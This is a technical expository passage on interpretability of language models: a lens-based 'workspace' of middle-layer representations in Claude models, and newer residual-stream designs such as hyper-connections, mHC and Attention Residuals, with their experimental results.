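The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which of them ranked among the lens's top 25 after each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had already read appeared somewhere in the middle layers, but only one or two at any single layer, so different layers can hold different words at the same token. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read, so the readout reflects the category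 more than the individual words.

### Where the middle band begins and ends

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. Between about layer 38 and layer 92, they are words for topics, categories and intermediate results. In the last few layers, they switch to the next output token. The researchers call the middle layers the workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information.

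To find the boundaries, they first computed how similar each layer's lens vectors for different words were to one another, then checked whether other layers had the same pattern of similarities. The layers fell into three blocks. They note that sampling only some layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models. Four other statistics changed at about the same depths.

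| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | almost never | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the word scores | near zero | high | falls |
| How often nearby tokens share a top word | near chance | well above chance | falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions the lens vectors span | small | large | rises again |

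Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out. It is zero for a bell curve and about 95 if 99 of 100 words score 0 and one scores 10. High values in the middle band mean that the readout gives a few words extreme scores, instead of spreading its scores as noise would. The third statistic distinguishes content that lasts over several tokens, such as a topic, from content that changes at each token, such as the next word.

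All of these measurements depend on the lens, so the lower edge may only show where the lens starts to work. Averaging across texts could hide content in early layers. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score in every text. The other two lenses can't be used as an independent check, because neither gave meaningful readouts in these layers. The tuned lens did predict the output better there, but almost entirely because of its constant offset, which is the same for every text.

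Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting hidden state $h(\alpha)$ had moved from the state for country B towards the state for country A:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\bigl(h(\alpha) - h(0)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(h(1) - h(0)\bigr)}{\lVert h(1) - h(0)\rVert^2}$$

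In early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. The test used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. The result supports a real change near the lower edge, although the transition had already narrowed considerably from about layer 21. It also shows only at what point the model settles on one country. Any network that identifies countries might settle this way, whether or not its later layers share the result widely.

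The weights provide evidence for such sharing. The researchers passed single directions through the next layer's MLP and measured the ratio of the output's length to the length for random directions. For lens vectors, the ratio was about 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it and fell again at the end. For the directions that individual neurons write, it stayed near 1 throughout. The neurons' input weights matched J-space directions most often early in the band, and their output weights did so most often late in it. The MLPs are therefore unusually sensitive to the lens vectors, but a direction tested alone may have a different effect in a full hidden state.

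Cheng and colleagues found a phase of high intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 and three other models that started at about 20% of the depth. The band begins later than that. Its upper edge, at about 92%, is closer to the point where the logit lens's top five tokens began to match the final top five in Qwen2.5.

### Calculating while copying a sentence

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". In the lower layers of the band, the top words included "arithmetic" and "math". "Nine" appeared further up, and "seven" above that, with "answer" and "equals" nearby. In the last layers, the top word was "edly", the next piece of the sentence. The model's output contained only the copied text.

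The subtraction needs the value of 3², so the order fits the rule that a step can use an earlier result only in a later layer. But the readout does not show that the model did both steps at this token. It may have calculated the numbers while reading the instruction, and attention may then have copied them to "ook" at different depths. In tests with many such expressions, the value appeared in the readout almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned the expression as when it asked the model to concentrate on it.

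A longer calculation gives firmer evidence that the model works out the steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens put 21 at the top of its ranking at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues then shifted the hidden state at a single layer towards states in which one of these numbers had a different value. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers.

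They also used the lens vectors to swap numbers in Sonnet 4.5 on the same problem. Replacing 42 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which result it replaced, so later layers must have carried out the remaining steps on it. The first addition appears to happen outside the J-space, since swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect.

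These steps happen in the last third of Opus 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that the second half of a language model only refines the next token. Csordás and colleagues found no such sequence in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B when they tested it on calculations. The models may differ, or replacing a whole hidden state with an average may miss a sequence that swapping single numbers reveals. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same model.

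### Swapping lens vectors

The exchange works on two lens vectors at a time. The researchers find the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_t$ that best describe the hidden state in terms of a source word's vector $v_s$ and a target word's vector $v_t$. They then exchange the coefficients:

$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t$$

If "Soccer" has a coefficient of 3 and "Rugby" has a coefficient of 0.5, the swap sets "Soccer" to 0.5 and "Rugby" to 3. The part of the hidden state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

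In the main test, the model had to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for one outside the model's ten most likely answers and counted how often the new item reached the top five.

To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state, they repeated the test with vectors obtained without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder.

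| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

They scaled all the changes to the same size, so a smaller change does not explain why the remainder failed. However, the test favours the lens. The lens's vectors are defined as the directions that make the model more likely to output particular words, so one would expect them to control which word it outputs.

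Two-hop questions are a harder test because the swapped word is an intermediate step rather than the answer. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate word in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word also took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so it is unlikely that the swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the answer "8".

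On a larger set of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers again split vectors obtained without the lens. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the relevant lens coefficients at their original values, the remainder's success rate dropped to 6%, so most of its effect depended on later layers writing the new concept into the J-space. The remainder still had far more influence here than in the naming test, so the two parts are less separate in reasoning than that test suggests.

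### What suppressing the J-space impairs

The researchers suppressed the J-space by finding the ten most active lens vectors at each token and removing the hidden state's component along each. They did this across a band of layers, with more layers in the heavier versions. They left words among the model's ten most likely outputs untouched, so that the test would affect internal steps and not just prevent the model from saying the answer.

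Even the heaviest version barely affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and grammar, or found answers in a given passage. But accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, and the model did much worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. Performance on maths word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

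Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, but the results are more mixed. Suppressing the J-space did not affect performance on multiple-choice questions but sharply reduced scores on TriviaQA, in which the model has to produce the fact itself. The form of the answer may matter as much as the kind of knowledge tested.

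Information can also affect the output without going through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the rest of the hidden state must have contained enough information about the language to do so.

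The effect of removing a word's lens vector also depends on the layer. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. On the 63 prompts tested, the early representation seems to help suppress the word and the later one to promote it.

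### What the lens leaves out

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging hidden states from passages that end just before a chosen word. The resulting vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but they sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Even with a complete vocabulary, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" would not show how the model relates these concepts.

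A poor match between concepts and tokens may also explain why some swaps fail. To test whether different tasks use the same lens vector, the researchers swapped words in prompts asking for various facts about them. The swaps produced the right answer for the new word in 42 of 48 cases with countries, but in none of 48 with number words. Doubling the strength of the swap helped in some of the tests overall. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that do not match the vectors for the number words.

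The lens is also limited by its linear approximation. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole hidden state, so Hewitt's objection to treating the residual stream as linear applies. Averaging also removes effects that depend on context. The swaps are more convincing than the readouts because they run the actual later layers instead of replacing them with an average matrix.

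### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the theory behind the paper, see close parallels with the brain but also differences in architecture. In their theory, specialised brain circuits work mostly in isolation, and a network of neurons with long connections shares selected information among them. They expect the brain to have dedicated cells for this sharing, whereas the J-space has no units of its own because its directions use the same entries of the hidden state that carry everything else.

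The brain also sustains shared information through loops, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth can partly replace time, since successive layers can carry out successive steps. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers.

In their first draft, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper had not shown an all-or-nothing transition, and proposed testing inputs of graded strength. Anthropic's researchers later added the experiment with mixed country names. Dehaene and Naccache accept that it shows such a transition, but say it is still unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble the brain's. Researchers still dispute whether any of this bears on conscious experience. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors consider the findings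 the strongest evidence from interpretability so far, but are still very uncertain.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, because its weights are not public. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the basic effect is less likely to be unique to Claude. The edges at layers 38 and 92 were measured in Sonnet 4.5, and other models may have them elsewhere.

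## Models that replace plain addition between layers

The logit lens, the Jacobian lens and most of the other tools described so far depend on the hidden state being a single running sum. Since 2024, several companies have trained language models that combine layer outputs in other ways, and some of these models are now publicly available. These models learn how much weight each layer gives to earlier outputs instead of adding them all equally, so the learned weights show which outputs each layer relies on.

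### What a fixed sum hides

In a pre-norm transformer, every sublayer receives the sum of all earlier updates, each with a weight of one. It can read the total along a feature direction, but not which sublayers contributed to it. Suppose layer 3 writes 5 along a direction, and a head in layer 12 writes −4 to remove most of it. A sublayer in layer 20 then reads 1. It can't recover the original 5 unless another layer has stored a copy along a different direction.

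*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, lists this loss among three drawbacks of plain addition. The other two are that attention and MLP sublayers receive the same sum, although they might work better with different mixtures of earlier outputs, and that the sum grows with depth, so later layers have to write longer vectors to have any influence.

### Several streams for each token

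Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed keeping several hidden states for each token. Each one forms its own residual stream. With $n$ streams, the rows of a matrix $X_l$ hold the $n$ vectors that enter sublayer $l$, and the update is

$$X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + w_l^{\top}\, F_l(r_l X_l)$$

The $n$ read weights in $r_l$ combine the streams into one input vector for the sublayer $F_l$. The write weights in $w_l$ set how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives. The $n \times n$ matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams without passing them through the sublayer. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the equation reduces to ordinary addition.

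Two streams would solve the problem in the example. If layer 3 writes 5 to both streams, the head in layer 12 writes −4 only to the first, and the mixing matrices leave the streams separate, layer 20 can read 1 from the first stream or 5 from the second.

All streams start as copies of the embedding, and the model adds them up before the unembedding. The initial weights make the network behave like a pre-norm transformer, so any other arrangement must be learned in training. In the dynamic version, the weights depend partly on the token. With four streams, this takes only 394,048 parameters in a model with 1.18 billion.

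Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance trained versions of the open model OLMo-1B on 500 billion tokens. With learned weights but only one stream, the validation loss was 2.819, slightly worse than the standard model's 2.811. The loss fell to 2.802 with two streams and 2.781 with four, but eight streams lowered it only slightly further, to 2.778.

Using four streams also reduced the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.581 to 2.559 and raised its average benchmark score from 70.1% to 71.0%. In a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, the score on the harder ARC questions rose from 41.8% to 47.8%, but the WinoGrande score rose by only 0.2 points.

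The wider state adds little computation, but it greatly increases the amount of data moved in and out of memory. With four streams, a sublayer's residual step reads about ten times as many numbers as plain addition and writes 13 times as many. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Frac-Connections*, reduced this data movement by dividing the existing hidden state into parts instead of adding more streams. They report that this keeps some of the benefit.

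### How mixing can make the signal explode

The mixing matrices multiply one another along the path from an early sublayer to a late one. Take two streams that both have the value 1 in some entry, and the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one sublayer, both values are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. After 60 sublayers, or 30 transformer layers, they are $1.1^{60}$, about 300. If the streams instead start at 1 and −1, each step multiplies their difference by 0.7, so almost none of it is left after 60 steps. Repeatedly applying a matrix that looks close to "no change" can therefore amplify what the streams share and erase their differences. Scaling the shortcut of a residual network by a constant compounds in the same way.

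In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek describe seeing this problem when they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections. The loss jumped unexpectedly at about step 12,000. To measure the amplification, they multiplied the mixing matrices together and took the largest sum of absolute values in any row or column. This sum would be 1 if the matrices left the streams unchanged, but it peaked at about 3,000.

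### DeepSeek's constraint on the mixing

In manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, the entries of the mixing matrix can't be negative, and every row and column must sum to one. The product of two such matrices has the same property, so the constraint holds across any number of layers. These matrices also can't lengthen the combined state.

The model enforces the constraint by making all entries positive, then dividing each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeating. For example, one round turns

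$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.57 & 0.43 \\ 0.40 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows now sum to one, and the columns sum to 0.97 and 1.03. DeepSeek's researchers used 20 rounds. Small errors remained, but the largest measured amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6.

The constraint preserves the total across streams, but mixing can shrink the differences between them. Suppose two streams have the values 5 and 1 in some entry, and the mixing matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). One step changes the values to 4.2 and 1.8. The total is still 6, but the difference has fallen from 4 to 2.4. After ten such steps, $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of the original difference is left. The streams would become nearly identical unless the sublayers kept writing different amounts to them. The identity matrix also satisfies the constraint and preserves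 all differences, so a trained model can keep its streams distinct by mixing very little.

Xie and colleagues trained models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and four streams. The table shows benchmark scores for the largest.

| Benchmark | Plain addition | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
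| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (recalled facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

Unconstrained hyper-connections already achieved most of the gain over plain addition, despite their instability. The constraint stabilised training and slightly improved results on most benchmarks. The final loss with mHC was 0.021 lower than with plain addition, and the advantage shrank only slightly between the smallest and largest models. After DeepSeek's engineers optimised the code, mHC increased training time by 6.7%.

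In a preliminary test of unconstrained hyper-connections, learned mixing alone reduced the loss by 0.022. Adding learned read weights brought the reduction to 0.025, and adding learned write weights brought it to 0.027. Xie and colleagues concluded that the exchange between streams matters most. However, they added mixing first, while the model still read from and wrote to all streams equally. Only mixing could then make identical streams differ, so its measured benefit may come from this effect, which learned read and write weights can also produce.

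### Attention over earlier layers

The Kimi Team's design, Attention Residuals, drops the running sum and lets each sublayer choose directly among earlier outputs. If $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$, the input to sublayer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\bigl(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\bigr)$$

This is the attention formula applied across depth, with the outputs of earlier sublayers for the same token in place of earlier tokens. Each sublayer has one learned query $q_l$, which is the same for all texts, but the weights vary between tokens because the outputs do. If three earlier outputs score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The normalisation keeps an output from scoring high merely because its vector is long.

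If the query is zero, all weights are equal and the sublayer receives the average of the earlier outputs. The average points in the same direction as the sum, and a pre-norm sublayer normalises its input, which removes the difference in length. A network whose queries start at zero, as in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), therefore begins as an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

A layer with nothing to add no longer has to write a vector near zero, because later layers can give its whole output a low weight. Later layers can't subtract an output, though, because softmax weights are never negative.

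Full Attention Residuals need every earlier output. In an 80-layer model, the last sublayer would choose among the embedding and 159 outputs. Keeping these costs little in small training runs, which store them anyway, but large runs split the network across many processors and would have to send all the outputs between them. The block form reduces the cost by adding outputs in the usual way within groups of sublayers. If $B_n$ is the set of sublayers in block $n$, its summary is

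$$b_n = \sum_{j \in B_n} v_j$$

Each sublayer then assigns weights to the embedding, the summaries of the completed blocks and the sum so far in its own block. The Kimi Team found that about eight blocks kept most of the benefit. In an 80-layer model with two sublayers per layer, each of the eight blocks has 20 sublayers, and a sublayer partway through the fifth block weights six vectors. It can give the third block more weight than the second, but it can't weight the layers within either block separately.

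Results in *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), which proposes a different design, support this compromise. The smallest model, with 0.12 billion parameters, had a validation loss of 2.9066 with the full form and 2.9081 with the better of two block versions. With 0.77 billion parameters, the losses were 2.5920 and 2.5921.

In the Kimi Team's own experiments, a model with the block form matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The sublayers' outputs stayed similar in length across depth instead of growing, and inference slowed by less than 2%. According to a copy of the project's summary on codeKK, scores with the new design rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU. GPQA-Diamond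 has only 198 questions, so the 7.5-point gain is about 15 questions.

### Variants that change what a layer mixes

One weight per output scales every part of that output equally, but a layer may need only part of what an earlier layer wrote. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) divides the hidden state into slices and computes separate weights for each. With four slices, a sublayer could take one quarter of its input mostly from layer 3 and another mostly from layer 19. The method computes these weights by splitting the existing query among the slices, so it adds no parameters.

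*Delta Attention Residuals* is about which vectors the sublayers should mix. With plain addition, a sublayer's output is also the change in the hidden state from one sublayer to the next. When every sublayer receives a new mixture instead, the output and the change are different vectors, and a designer has to choose which to mix.

The two main designs can be used together, since one keeps several streams at the current depth and the other retrieves information from earlier depths. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines four streams with attention over blocks, in models with up to 17.4 billion parameters.

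### Which earlier outputs layers prefer

Zhu and colleagues calculated what their 16-layer OLMo model had learned to read. For a given text, the hyper-connection weights can be multiplied out, which gives the input to sublayer $k$ as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} c_{kj}\, v_j$$

In a pre-norm transformer, every $c_{kj}$ is 1. In the trained model, most sublayers gave high weights to the few outputs just before them and to a few of the earliest, especially the embedding and the first layer's MLP. The importance of that MLP fits the earlier finding that language models break down without their first layer.

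The embedding contributed to most sublayers, but the model had removed it from the final state. OLMo-1B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so any part of the embedding left in the final state would raise the score of the current token.

In roughly the first half of the network, attention outputs mattered mainly to the MLP directly after them and hardly at all to later layers, while MLP outputs continued to matter over more layers. This makes sense if early attention mostly collects information, such as the earlier pieces of a name, for the next MLP to process. In at least one place, an MLP gave almost no weight to the attention output just before it, so the two could have run in parallel.

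These weights come from one model with about a billion parameters. How much an output adds to the mixture depends on its length as well as its weight, so an output with a weight of 0.5 and a length of 10 adds more than one with a weight of 1 and a length of 2. Zhu and colleagues note that the MLP outputs were much longer than the attention outputs.

The evidence on Attention Residuals supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Maxim AI's *Attention Residuals*, a blog post by a software company, describes the learned weights as mostly concentrated on nearby layers, with some connections that reach far back. The embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout the network, and attention sublayers drew on a wider range of depths than MLPs did. If this account is accurate, layers in both of these quite different mechanisms mostly build on recent results while keeping access to the original token.

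### How trained models use their streams

A model with four streams doesn't have to use all of them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained and released an mHC model with 781 million parameters. They set two of its streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of the two and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{one restored}}}{D_{\text{both removed}}}$$

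Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. If removing both streams causes a divergence of 2 and restoring one reduces it to 0.5, the recovery is 75%.

When the researchers removed streams 0 and 2, restoring only stream 0 repaired 81% of the damage on average and restoring only stream 2 repaired 75%, so either could largely compensate for the loss of the other. For streams 1 and 3, the figures were 67% and 82%. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar representations at many layers, so similarity alone did not show that they were interchangeable.

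In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained small models with four streams, using a more efficient version of mHC, and found that the models relied mainly on one stream. That stream supplied most of the sublayers' input, received most of their output and grew much longer than the others. It also held most of the interpretable features from layer 4 onwards. They suggest that a small early advantage reinforces itself, since a longer stream contributes more to the next input and then receives more of the output.

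The streams exchanged little after the first layers. When Alimaskina and colleagues trained models with learned mixing only at every sixth layer and the identity matrix elsewhere, perplexity on the main test text fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and rose from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. But the large model got clearly worse on text from another source, where its perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

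Part of the cause was that the streams started out identical. In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied each copy of the embedding by its own learned factors, which started at similar values. This made the streams' lengths more equal and reduced perplexity on the main test text in all four models compared. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) assigns the streams different roles by giving them different training objectives.

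The largest study so far found a different pattern. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, four streams and 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. To count how many streams a sublayer effectively uses, they converted its weights to shares $p_j$ and computed

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

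The result is 4 if the sublayer uses all four streams equally and 1 if it uses only one. Shares of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 give 1.7. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

No single stream dominated the whole network. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 were the main source at 36 of the 42 later sublayers. The streams' vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.4, so they had not become copies of one another. This model differs from the small ones in size, training data and the exact form of the constraint, any of which could explain the different result. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), which adds streams during fine-tuning, also found little evidence of a dominant stream, although mixing again stayed close to the identity.

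Zhao and colleagues then changed the trained model without retraining it.

| Change | Perplexity | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.3% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | not reported |
| Fixed average mixing in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 84.0% |
| Read only the three largest weights | 11.42 | 83.8% |
| Write only to the three largest weights | 11.46 | 84.2% |
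| Read only the two largest weights | 12.51 | 81.3% |
| Write only to the two largest weights | 12.72 | 77.6% |

Mixing thus matters in the first half of the network and hardly at all in the second. Even in the first half, the model did almost as well when each sublayer used the same mixing matrix for every token. Late mixing may be weak because it is of little use, or because repeated normalisation makes the gradient too weak for the model to learn it, but the trained model doesn't show which.

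The last change affected the benchmarks unevenly, which the average score doesn't show. Performance fell most in mathematics, as it did in the experiments on deleted layers. Accuracy on maths word problems dropped from 95.8% to 58.2%, while accuracy on MMLU stayed at 85.4%. An effective count of about two streams therefore doesn't mean that the other two are dispensable.

### Released models

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest case of a large public model with learned mixing between streams. Zhao and colleagues list two others that keep four streams but simplify the design. Tencent's Hy4-preview uses the identity matrix for mixing, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines four branches with gates that depend on the input. Using the identity matrix is consistent with the weak mixing in the late layers of DeepSeek's model, although mixing in its early layers was important.

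*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the block form of Attention Residuals, with four transformer layers per block. Raschka notes in *attention residuals* that the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model released by Moonshot AI uses ordinary addition, and that Moonshot AI trained the version with Attention Residuals as a separate experiment.

### Tools built on a single running sum

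Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. How much of a method survives depends on what it measures. With mHC, a sublayer's direct contribution to the output remains easy to calculate. Let $s_l$ be the sum of all streams at sublayer $l$. Because each column of the mixing matrix sums to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing $s_l$, and so

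$$s_L = s_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} W_l\, v_l$$

where $L$ is the number of sublayers, $v_l$ is the output of sublayer $l$ and $W_l$ is the total of its write weights. If the model adds up its streams before the unembedding, as the original hyper-connections do, each logit still splits into one contribution per sublayer. The column sums are only approximately one in practice, so an exact calculation needs the actual mixing matrices.

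Connections between two sublayers are harder to trace. With several streams, a researcher has to multiply the virtual weights between them (the product of the earlier one's output matrix and the later one's input matrix) by

$$r_k\, A_{k-1} \cdots A_{l+1}\, w_l^{\top}$$

for an earlier sublayer $l$ and a later one $k$. If this number is zero, the later sublayer receives nothing directly from the earlier one, however well their matrices match. In the dynamic versions it varies from token to token, so the trained matrices alone no longer determine the connection.

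A researcher must also choose whether to apply the logit lens to one stream or to the sum of the streams, and whether to patch one stream or all four. Changing a stream may also change the later read, write and mixing weights. Peng and colleagues prevented this by freezing the mixing weights at their original values. This isolates the effect of the streams' content but leaves out part of the model's normal response.

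With Attention Residuals, every sublayer forms its own mixture of earlier outputs, so there is no single hidden state between two layers to apply the logit lens to. For a given text, the final state is still a weighted sum of outputs, so each output's direct contribution can be calculated from the recorded weights. In the full form, ablation also works much as before, because setting one output to zero changes the weights of all the others by the same factor, and the next normalisation removes that factor. In the block form, removing an output changes the summary of its block and therefore the weight that later sublayers give to everything else in that block.
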